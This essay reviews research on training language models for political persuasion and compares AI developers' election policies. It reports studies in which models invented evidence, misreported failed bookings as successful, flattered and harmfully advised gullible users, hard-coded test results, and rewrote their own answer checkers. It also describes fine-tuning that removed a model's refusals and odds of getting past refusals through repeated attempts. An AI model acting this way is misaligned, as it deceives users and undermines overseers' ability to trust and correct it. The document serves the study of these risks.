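Researchers are trying to build better simulations of listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a model to update its beliefs according to formulas from psychology and economics, including some that describe biased or motivated reasoning. This gives developers more control over how the simulated listener reasons, but a formula for motivated reasoning still has to match how the voters a campaign wants to reach actually think.

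### An instruction to use only true claims

The best evidence with human listeners comes from experiments that prompted a model, without any new training. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. They then talked with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory had another conversation that corrected the false claims.

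The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In two of them, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, which had 818 participants, the prompt instead required accurate and truthful arguments. A model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | False claims | Belief after arguing against it | False claims |
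|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, must be truthful | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to persuade people of conspiracy theories by about three-fifths. Its ability to argue against them fell only slightly, and that drop could easily be due to chance. This difference makes sense because an automated check rated 91% of the theories false, and there is usually much more true material to use against a false theory than for it.

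Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the truthful version didn't do so, and in those conversations belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Those figures roughly reproduce the overall result:

$$0.852 \times 7.6 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.3$$

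The paper attributes the drop largely to these failures to comply. By this calculation, they explain about two-fifths of it, and weaker arguments explain the rest. The split is approximate because the model probably refused most often on the least plausible theories.

There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the comparison. Costello and colleagues call the third experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately. They also recruited its participants separately, and this group was about 11 years younger on average than the one in the second experiment. The comparison model also had explicit permission to lie, so the comparison probably overstates what the instruction would add to an ordinary prompt.

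A fourth experiment suggests that developers can build in a similar constraint, though a model's capability doesn't guarantee that it will stay truthful under pressure to persuade. Four newer models had permission to invent evidence. When asked to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three complied in most conversations, and their share of false claims ranged from 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

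The truthful GPT-4o still moved people toward theories that were mostly false, partly by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could describe a real, decades-old government cover-up and let the listener infer that a new one is under way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found statements that were true but misleading in 37% of conversations with AI persuaders. One of its analyses linked such statements to successful persuasion, but another found that link only for flattery. Human and AI judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. That would make paltering hard to penalize in training, because the judge has to identify it reliably.

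### Whether this carries over to political issues

On many political issues, the true evidence is less one-sided than it usually is for a conspiracy theory. Someone arguing for free city buses can cite ridership and household savings, and someone arguing against them can cite cost and crowding. Each side resembles the model that argued against a conspiracy theory, which lost little persuasiveness when it had to be truthful. An accuracy rule might therefore reduce persuasion less in politics than the main result suggests.

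Data from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a model could drop its false claims and keep most of its persuasive effect. The penalty seems to have reduced persuasiveness far more in the courtroom, possibly because an honest prosecutor can use only the evidence on the list, whereas a model arguing about buses can draw on everything it knows about transport. The courtroom may therefore exaggerate how much persuasiveness a model loses by being honest.

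But a model can run out of true claims in politics too, which probably explains why the facts prompt made GPT-4o less accurate. Telling the model to be truthful could prevent this if it responds by making fewer claims, though it would then be somewhat less persuasive.

An accuracy rule also wouldn't affect every political side equally. If one candidate's case depends on a claim that an election was stolen, a model held to the rule will be less persuasive for that candidate, or will refuse to help. Supporters of the rule can reply that no candidate has a right to a persuasive falsehood. They are right when the claim is false, but the rule relies on the model to judge what is true, and its judgment may be biased. If fact-checkers keep rating chatbots for right-leaning candidates as less accurate, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a penalty for inaccuracy would affect those candidates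 more, whatever the reason for the lower ratings.

A direct test would train a model on the measured opinions of real people, have it argue both sides of many issues, and penalize each false claim. Researchers could gradually raise the penalty and measure how much persuasiveness the model lost with each improvement in accuracy. None of these studies did that. El and Zou trained on elections without a penalty, Wei and colleagues used a penalty without human listeners, and Costello and colleagues had human listeners but changed only the prompt. Their results are enough to reject the claim that training for persuasion must make a model steadily more dishonest, but they give a campaign little basis for promising that its own model will stay accurate after training on real voters.

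## Does training for persuasion make a model more deceptive in general?

A model that learns to invent evidence is a problem for anyone it argues with. It would be a much bigger problem if the same training made the model lie to people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Deception could increase in three places:

- in the trained task, where a model trained to argue for free buses tells more lies about buses
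- in other persuasion, where the same model also lies to sell a house
- outside persuasion, where it lies although nobody asked it to persuade anyone, for example by reporting that a program passed its tests when it failed

Training a model for persuasion would endanger everyone who uses it only if the training also made the model more deceptive in other tasks. If the model lied only when persuading, a developer could avoid using it to persuade voters and buyers and still offer it as a coding assistant.

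Researchers have found that models were more deceptive in the trained task after training, both in the courtroom and in some simulated elections. Wei and colleagues also found more fabrication in other kinds of persuasion, when they had the models they trained as prosecutors sell houses and give nutrition advice. El and Zou call their result "emergent misalignment", a term that usually refers to bad behavior outside the trained task, but they measured it only in the tasks they had trained on.

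The courtroom models also became worse at recognizing fabrications, but this doesn't show that they became more deceptive in general. Failing to recognize a falsehood is a mistake rather than a lie, and the questions were all about court evidence.

### How narrow training could change a model's character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in ways unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) lists later studies that produced the same effect with mistaken medical advice, flawed financial guidance and wrong answers to math problems.

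The proposed explanation is that narrow training can shift a model's general character. The same parameters produce the model's code, medical advice and small talk, and training examples don't specify how widely their lesson applies. Suppose training rewards a model for inventing confessions in court. This could strengthen a narrow habit, such as inventing evidence when playing a prosecutor, or a broad one, such as saying whatever gets the desired result. Both habits produce the same courtroom speeches, so the reward doesn't favor the narrow one. If the broad habit is easier to strengthen, perhaps because the model has read about many people who lie in every part of their lives, the model will start to lie outside court too.

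As El and Zou note, Turner and colleagues found that a very small adjustment to a model can trigger emergent misalignment. The adjustment was a rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can change a layer's parameters in only one direction. This would make sense if training only has to strengthen a single broad trait, though other explanations are possible.

Inventing evidence to win over a juror is also a case of reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. A more familiar case is a coding model that hard-codes the answers a test checks for instead of solving the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of whether reward hacking spreads. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models that had learned to reward hack in some tasks also did so in others.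 Denison and colleagues designed a series of tasks to lead models from flattery to tampering with their own reward, but saw this tampering only very rarely. So reward hacking can spread to other tasks, but it doesn't inevitably lead to worse behavior.

### Training on wrong answers

Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one subject makes it dishonest in others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers about code, math or medicine. The wrong code was insecure, as in Betley and colleagues' work.

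A test of honesty has to distinguish lying from ignorance. MASK, one of the two tests they used, does this by comparing two answers from the same model. The tester first asks a plain question, *x*, to find out what the model treats as true. The tester then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently, *x*<sub>press</sub>. If *M* stands for the model's answer, the model is dishonest when

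$$M(x_{\text{press}}) \neq M(x)$$

In one example, the model had information that investigators had found harmful substances in a product, but it described the product to customers as healthy.

Training on wrong answers or insecure code sharply lowered honesty scores on several parts of MASK. One part gives the model facts in private and encourages it to tell the user a false story. On this part, a model trained on correct math scored 56.9, and one trained on wrong math scored 34.3. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On requests to write disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong math didn't lower it.

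The other test, DeceptionBench, also uses the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It counts a reply as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with what the model treats as true but the final answer contradicts it. Of the original Llama model's replies, 26.9% were deceptive.

| Subject of the training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
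| Math | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Wrong answers increased deception in every row of the table, but by uneven amounts. Severely insecure code left the model about as deceptive as it was before any training. Some of this variation is probably chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, which would give each one a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The 12-point difference in medicine is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences could be noise.

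These results show that narrow training can make a model less honest in unrelated situations, but the experiment didn't test whether training a model to persuade has this effect. Every example in the bad datasets was also wrong, whereas persuasive conversations would contain many true claims.

Hu and colleagues' next experiment is more relevant because they mixed a small number of wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. With only 1% wrong answers, the honesty of Qwen2.5-7B on the MASK questions about private facts fell by 25% compared with the original model. Llama's fell by 8%. On DeceptionBench, however, Llama showed no clear increase in deception until 30% of the answers were wrong. At 5%, it deceived in 21.1% of cases, compared with 25.7% for a version trained on clean data. The share of wrong answers that did harm therefore ranged from 1% to about 30%, depending on the model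 and the test.

The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, math and coding hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss of honesty.

### Training on what users like

Persuasion training rewards a model for how people react to it. Williams and colleagues studied a similar reward by training Llama-3-8B to get good ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that users rated highest and less likely to give the kinds they rated lowest. The conversations were about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

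The model learned a different bad habit in each setting. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through. In political conversations, it inferred the user's views from the question and strongly agreed with them, even when they were extreme. When users talked about problems such as addiction, it encouraged them to give in, because the simulated users liked that.

Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers also trained models with only a few users who did. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from background notes describing them as gullible, and gave harmful advice only to them. In another version, the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model used that difference to identify the susceptible users.

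These habits consistently carried over to new topics within the same kind of conversation, and often to other kinds of conversation too. That is some evidence that they spread beyond persuasion, since a false report about a booking isn't an attempt to change anyone's opinion. But in all of these settings, a model could get better ratings by misleading or flattering the user, so the results don't show that it would also mislead people when it had nothing to gain.

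Standard tests often missed the problem. The trained models frequently scored about the same as the original on two tests of flattery and one of toxic language. When only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores. A persuasion-trained model could likewise seem honest in a general test and still deceive the few voters who look easiest to fool.

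Hu and colleagues later combined the two kinds of experiment. Their model played a therapist to simulated users. Some users were benign, and others were biased, meaning they wanted approval for harmful plans. After each conversation, the user rated the replies. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations and then gave it the same honesty tests as before.

| Share of biased users | Deceptive replies on DeceptionBench |
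|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The paper's abstract emphasizes the increase when 10% of users were biased, but that increase is four or five more deceptive replies in a test of about 180 questions, and the rate was lower at 20%. The overall rise from 27.9% to 36.5% is more convincing. The result for small groups was clearer on MASK. When 5% of users were biased, the score for private facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9, or from 48.0 to 41.4 with a training method that also used the lowest-rated conversations.

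This is the nearest thing to evidence that persuasion training would make a model more deceptive in general, because the researchers selected the training data by listeners' reactions and then tested honesty in unrelated situations. But the biased users rewarded the model for agreeing with them, whereas a persuader is rewarded for getting listeners to agree with it, and flattery alone won't do that if they start out on the other side. Although neither reward depends on the truth, a model may learn different habits from each. The users were language models, and Hu and colleagues say that studies with real people should come next.

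### The missing study of political persuasion

A search of recent preprints found no study that trained a model for political persuasion and then tested its honesty on unrelated tasks. In the closest study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. They fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other.

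The researchers divided 835 Americans into five groups. Each group read either neutral text or one model's arguments on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The model with persuasion training changed readers' positions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the model trained only on conspiracy pages. The final stage added almost nothing (0.03).

The experiment measured how far readers' views shifted, so it isn't evidence about honesty. Testing the same models for honesty wouldn't settle the question either, because every version trained for persuasion had already been trained on conspiracy pages. If one of them lied about unrelated matters, nobody could tell which stage of training was responsible.

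The conspiracy stage was needed because even the altered model refused an instruction to make a text more persuasive. Training on conspiracy pages made it comply, so narrow training did change how the model behaved in a different task. Losing a tendency to refuse is a much smaller change than becoming deceptive, but it shows that the effects of such training can extend beyond its subject.

### Reasons to doubt that deception would spread

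Some ways of optimizing for persuasion can't change a model's character. A campaign can use a reward model to pick among a model's drafts, or prompt the model to be persuasive, without changing the model's parameters. If the campaign stops using the reward model or the prompt, it still has the original model.

Fine-tuning and RL change a model's parameters, but a campaign that retrains an open-weight model changes only its own copy, so people who use the original are unaffected. They would be at risk only if a developer included persuasion in a general-purpose model's training. Wei and colleagues think this is realistic because developers already train their leading models for work that requires persuasion, such as negotiating and running a company. A developer could therefore create the problem without any interest in politics.

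Another reason for doubt is that persuasion can rest on true claims. Hu and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers, but in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made models almost five points more accurate. If false training data is what makes a model more deceptive, training it to persuade accurately should do little harm.

But in RL on opinion change, the model writes its own conversations instead of learning from a fixed set of true ones, and the reward favors whatever changes opinions. In the courtroom, that soon included fabrication. Hu and colleagues' result for 1% wrong answers suggests that even occasional falsehoods could matter, although a few false claims in a long argument may affect a model differently from an entirely wrong answer.

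How developers frame the training may matter as much as its content. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to produce the bad behavior during training. Because the model can then produce it by following instructions, training is less likely to make the model misbehave in general. Most of the behavior should disappear when people later use the model without those instructions.

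*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test of this in which a small model, Qwen-2-7B, was trained on coding solutions that cheated by hard-coding the expected test results. Training instructions that asked for cheating reduced how much the model learned to cheat. With two of the four instructions, the model solved problems better after training than before, even though every solution it had learned from was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

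The method has also worked with RL. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles, and the prompt told them they could rewrite the file that checked their answers. They did so nearly 100% of the time during training. When the researchers removed that hint, the models almost stopped doing it.

Developers already use inoculation prompting on large models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reward hacking in production RL in 2025, and Anthropic has described using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites evidence that the protection is only partial in RL, and a 2026 finding that a sentence similar in form to the training instruction can bring the bad behavior back, even if the sentence means the opposite. A user who tells the model never to invent evidence might therefore cause it to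 invent some.

This research suggests that the existing persuasion experiments were set up in a way that makes deception especially likely to spread. Wei and colleagues told their prosecutor to be honest, and El and Zou told their models to be faithful to the candidate's biography. Both then rewarded the models for persuading their audience, whether or not they had obeyed. A model could learn from this to ignore instructions about honesty whenever lying earns more reward, which is a much broader lesson than how to argue a case. Dalmiere and colleagues unintentionally went further by asking the model, in their prompt for the conspiracy stage, to be "helpful, truthful and honest". Nobody has tested whether such prompts make deception spread more, but the explanation for why inoculation works implies that they would.

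A campaign could give a model permission to invent evidence during training and withdraw that permission before the model talks to voters. The model should then lose any persuasive skill that depended on inventing evidence, so the campaign might gain less from the training than it expected.

Developers can also penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behavior. El and Zou report that Kaczér and colleagues found this penalty reduced emergent misalignment but made the model perform worse.

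### An experiment that could settle it

This question is easier to answer than most in this debate because the experiment doesn't need real voters. Researchers could take a small and a large model from each of at least two open-weight families and train five copies of each model in different ways. Four copies would discuss the same policy issues with the same simulated listeners for the same number of training steps, and the fifth would learn from wrong medical answers.

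This table gives the expected amount of deception outside persuasion for each copy.

| Training | If deception spreads | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for clear, balanced explanations | Baseline | Baseline |
| Reward for opinion change only | Well above baseline | Baseline |
| Reward for opinion change, minus a penalty for each false claim | Slightly above baseline, or at it | Baseline |
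| Reward for opinion change, with permission to invent evidence during training | Slightly above baseline, or at it | Baseline |
| Fine-tuning on wrong medical answers | Above baseline | Above baseline |

The balanced explainer is the baseline because any further training can change a model's honesty a little. The copy trained on wrong medical answers is used to check whether the tests can detect a loss of honesty. Hu and colleagues' results suggest it should become less honest. If the tests don't detect this, finding no such loss in the persuaders isn't evidence that they stayed honest.

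The choice of honesty tests matters most. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of question in MASK, several of which resemble persuasion, such as requests to write disinformation and situations that encourage the model to make up statistics. The model that praised a harmful product to customers was making a sales pitch. That is far from the training of a model trained on insecure code, but in a model trained to persuade voters, it would only show that deception had spread to other kinds of persuasion.

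MASK questions fit better if they test whether the model states widely documented facts honestly under pressure, or whether it sticks to a falsehood it has already told. Researchers would still have to remove any that require the model to persuade someone. They could add tasks in which the honest answer is unwelcome, such as admitting that a booking failed or that a program still has a bug.

Williams and colleagues found that their models behaved well with most users, so the tests should also vary who appears to be asking, including people who seem trusting or gullible. They also found that training distorted the models' written reasoning until it justified whatever had earned a reward. DeceptionBench counts a reply as deceptive only if the reasoning is still correct, so a model whose reasoning had come to support a falsehood would pass. Testers should find out what the model treats as true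 in a separate conversation, after the training.

The number of questions has to be much larger than in DeceptionBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two copies that deceive at a rate of about *p*, researchers need roughly this many questions for each copy:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If *p* is 25% and *d* is 5 percentage points, that comes to about 1,200 questions. MASK has just over 1,500, but far fewer are of the suitable kinds, so researchers would have to write more. They should also repeat each training run several times, because the same training can produce somewhat different models.

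If only the copy trained purely on opinion change became more deceptive outside persuasion, that would be evidence against the reward, and a developer could respond by adding the penalty for false claims. If the copy with the penalty also became more deceptive, that would be a strong argument for keeping persuasion out of the training of any general-purpose model, however accurate its claims. If the copy trained on wrong medical answers became more deceptive but every persuader stayed at the baseline, opponents of persuasion training would have to base their argument on the harm it does to the people the model tries to persuade.

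## What developers forbid, and whether their rules can hold

A campaign can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a capable chatbot instead of training its own. The company can set limits in two ways. It has a usage policy with rules on what customers may do, and it can close the account of anyone who breaks them. It also writes a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and trains the model to match.

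Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy mentions optimizing for persuasion. OpenAI restricts campaign messages produced at scale, whether or not they are true, while Anthropic mainly restricts deception. A campaign that ran an honest, clearly labeled chatbot would therefore break OpenAI's rules but could comply with Anthropic's.

### Campaign rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from November 20, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities." The same clause was in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), adopted on October 29, 2025, as a single set of rules for all its products, so it applied throughout the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

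OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This makes the clause much narrower than the ban on all campaign work it seems to be when read alone. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarize polls and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails or texts, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks with the public. The same limits apply to volunteers and pressure groups.

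OpenAI has been concerned about the scale of political use for years. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on its forum, quotes Kim Malfacini of its trust and safety team, who told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but that OpenAI was trying to prevent "scaled use". The company now explains that it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reason for a delay, but OpenAI hasn't said how anyone would know when enough time had passed. When the company introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, its *Ad policies* also excluded political content from them.

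The definition leaves a large gap for arguments about issues. A chatbot that argues for rent control doesn't support a candidate, party or ballot measure unless rent control is on the ballot. The separate ban on lobbying might cover such arguments, but OpenAI's article doesn't define lobbying. Most of the 707 issues in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues probably fall into this gap.

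Anthropic began with a stricter rule and has relaxed it twice. In June 2024 it prohibited using its model Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users objected that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, the company allowed campaign content unless it was deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters.

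Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced another revision, effective November 12. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalized voter targeting to allow legitimate work, such as preparing voter information in different languages. This loosened the rule on targeting, although Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, presents the revision as a tightening of election policy before the midterms. The revision took effect nine days after the vote, so the old ban still applied on election day.

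Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains the current text. The table compares it with the version it replaced and with OpenAI's rules.

| Activity | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Anthropic, from September 2025 | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | Prohibited at scale | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
| Lobbying | Prohibited | Allowed unless based on false information | No separate rule, but false political information prohibited |
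| Personalized voter targeting | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed unless deceptive or a misuse of personal data |
| Impersonation | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited, except clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
| Discouraging voting | Prohibited | Prohibited if by deception or intimidation | Prohibited if by deception or intimidation |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on discouraging voting differ more than they seem to. Anthropic's rule applies only to deception or intimidation, so it doesn't cover an activist who sincerely calls for an election boycott. OpenAI prohibits "demobilization" whether or not it involves either, so it might count the same appeal as a violation.

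Anthropic's current policy also meets part of what supporters of conditional persuasion ask for. A chatbot that talks with the public must disclose that it is an AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Customers may not hide who sponsors a message or spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties or policies. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments contained almost seven false claims each, so a campaign that optimized only for opinion change could easily violate the rule on false information. But the policy sets no maximum number of errors and doesn't require an independent audit. If Anthropic enforced the rule literally, a customer could lose its account over one wrong figure about bus ridership, so in practice the company has to choose which errors to act on.

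Some limits on optimization come from rules about training other models. Anthropic requires permission to train a model on Claude's output, so a campaign would need permission to build a reward model from Claude's conversations with voters. OpenAI's new restriction covers training material for models meant to replace its own, so it would probably apply to a campaign that fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's most persuasive conversations and then used Llama instead. OpenAI explains that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But neither restriction stops a campaign from building a reward model from other conversations and using it to choose among Claude's drafts.

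OpenAI may also approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, and Anthropic may write different terms for some government customers. Neither lists political persuasion as an example of such an exception, but anyone worried about a company favoring one political side would want to know who receives them.

### From changing no minds to avoiding targeted manipulation

OpenAI's 2024 default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind," covered every topic, but customers and users could override it. Taken literally, it would have discouraged the model from correcting someone who had the wrong date for an election. By February 2025, OpenAI had a much narrower rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" among the platform rules, which rank above instructions from customers and users.

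The October 2025 version kept the distinction between manipulating particular people or groups and writing for a broad audience. In it, OpenAI also promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation in any deployment. Under this version and the usage policy together, the model should refuse manipulative requests, and customers should not run large campaign messaging operations even if each message is harmless.

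OpenAI has understandable reasons for treating a speech differently from a tailored message. Opponents can hear a speech to a broad audience, check its claims and answer them. If a candidate promises lower fares to passengers and higher fares to drivers' unions in the same speech, somebody will notice. With private messages, each group may see only the promise made to it. A message written for one person can also exploit something the writer knows about her, such as a recent bereavement or a fear of crime.

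But this distinction differs from the one between persuasion and manipulation. A speech to a whole country can exploit fear, and a letter to one farmer can honestly explain how a water bill would affect her farm. Because OpenAI's rule specifies "manipulation", it should allow the farmer's letter. To apply the rule, however, the model has to judge what counts as manipulation, which philosophers still disagree about. It usually has to do so from one request, with no way to find out how the customer will use the answer.

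*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, puts more weight on how Claude itself influences people and on their right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company applies the constitution's principle of political even-handedness. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigor by rewarding replies that show the values the company wants, and it adds instructions about political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its chat service.

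Those added instructions don't necessarily apply when voters talk with a campaign's chatbot. A campaign that builds its own product on Claude writes its own instructions and can ask for one-sided arguments. Even-handedness then means that Claude should help the opposing campaign equally well, but a voter who talks with either campaign's chatbot may not hear a balanced account.

Publishing these documents also lets outsiders object to the rules and check whether the model behaves as promised, though the supplier still chooses them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the Model Spec to the company's view that a few people should not control AI.

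### Three requests from a campaign

Suppose a city council candidate who supports free buses asks a language model for a stump speech, a letter to a named voter, and a thousand versions of a message for different demographic groups. Assume all the claims are true and the campaign obtained its data lawfully.

| Request | OpenAI's usage policy | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's current usage policy |
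|---|---|---|---|
| A stump speech | Allowed, if a person delivers it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A letter to one named voter | Probably prohibited | Depends on whether it is manipulative | Allowed |
| A thousand versions by demographic group | Prohibited | Depends on whether they are manipulative | Allowed |

OpenAI's policy clearly allows a candidate to write a speech with a model's help, even if she wants it to be as persuasive as possible. The policy doesn't distinguish between a speech she edits by instinct and one she chooses from twenty drafts because it moved a test audience most. So it permits some optimization for political persuasion, provided that the result reaches the public through a person.

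The letter is harder to classify. OpenAI's prohibited examples include "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution," even if someone reviews them before they go out. But one letter isn't "scaled" in the ordinary sense, and a volunteer might reasonably want help writing to a neighbor. The safest reading for her is that she may ask for talking points and write the letter herself. This seems a little absurd for one neighbor, but it makes sense if OpenAI can't tell her apart from a campaign that will ask for ten thousand more letters.

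A model has the same difficulty. It can recognize what a campaign is doing if the campaign requests all thousand versions at once, but if software requests them separately, each request looks like the volunteer's. The company can then find the pattern only by monitoring the account, and it may miss it if the campaign uses many accounts.

Anthropic's current policy permits all three requests on the stated assumptions, but its September 2025 policy would have prohibited the thousand versions and probably the letter. The change helps a campaign that wants to explain a bus scheme in Spanish and Vietnamese. It also lets a campaign send one argument to young renters and another to retired homeowners, as long as neither message deceives anyone. The policy leaves open whether it is deceptive to give each group only the true facts it will like.

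### Does a rule on targeting fit the evidence?

If the rule against personalization is meant to make models less persuasive, it seems to restrict the wrong thing, since personalization added less than half a percentage point in the 2025 experiments. Prompting models to supply facts and evidence added several times as much, and neither company restricts that. A campaign could send every voter the same fact-filled argument and persuade almost as well.

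However, those experiments measured the benefit of changing the message, whereas campaigns also use personal data to choose whom to contact. Suppose only one voter in four is open to changing her mind, and the average effect of 9.4 percentage points comes entirely from those voters. Each of them then moves by

$$\frac{9.4}{0.25} = 37.6 \text{ pp}$$

A campaign that could identify these voters in advance would get four times the effect from each conversation with the same argument. Real voters don't divide this neatly, and no campaign could identify them perfectly. Still, the example shows that targeting can matter even when personalizing the text has only a small effect. OpenAI's ban on deciding which voter gets which message directly covers this kind of targeting.

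A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Some models that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, gave harmful advice only to users who seemed gullible. A campaign's model might learn to frighten the few voters who respond to fear while treating everyone else normally, and the average personalization effect would barely change.

The rule also has justifications unrelated to persuasive effect. A voter may object to a campaign knowing about her illness even if the information doesn't help it persuade her, and outsiders find it harder to check a thousand messages than one. These reasons support rules on personal data and on publishing the messages, but they give less support to treating an untargeted chatbot as safe, because the experiments found that such chatbots can persuade people quite well. OpenAI's ban on public-facing campaign chatbots fits that evidence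 better than any rule about targeting does.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its released models didn't yet fully match the spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company published the prompts it used to test its models with an earlier version, so outsiders could run the same tests.

*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, is the broadest outside audit. They took more than 100 statements from developers' published specifications, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the replies of 16 models from six developers. Even when a developer's own models were the judges, the researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The audit covered many kinds of behavior, so this figure is not a failure rate for political manipulation. The judges may also share the blind spots of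 the models they judge.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported results from testing its models on 600 political prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, failing on about one prompt.

A perfect score on 300 harmful prompts doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails none of *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is

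$$\frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

The more serious limitation is that people who want to break the rules don't stop after one refusal. Anthropic therefore also simulated longer conversations, in which someone tried step by step to run an influence operation with fake personas or invented content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts against Opus 4.7 would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

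$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic might close the account before the twentieth attempt. An inappropriate response in the test may also fall well short of a working influence operation. But even if the model rarely fails with ordinary users, a determined user who keeps trying can have a high chance of getting an inappropriate response.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign without a person guiding each step. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. So refusals now prevent much misuse that the models are capable of.

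Independent results are more mixed. Recent Claude models almost never complied when Kowal and colleagues asked them to argue for harmful positions, but Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested a newer model with different prompts. Together, the results suggest that a model can refuse an obvious request for election misinformation and still make many false claims when simply asked to argue a case.

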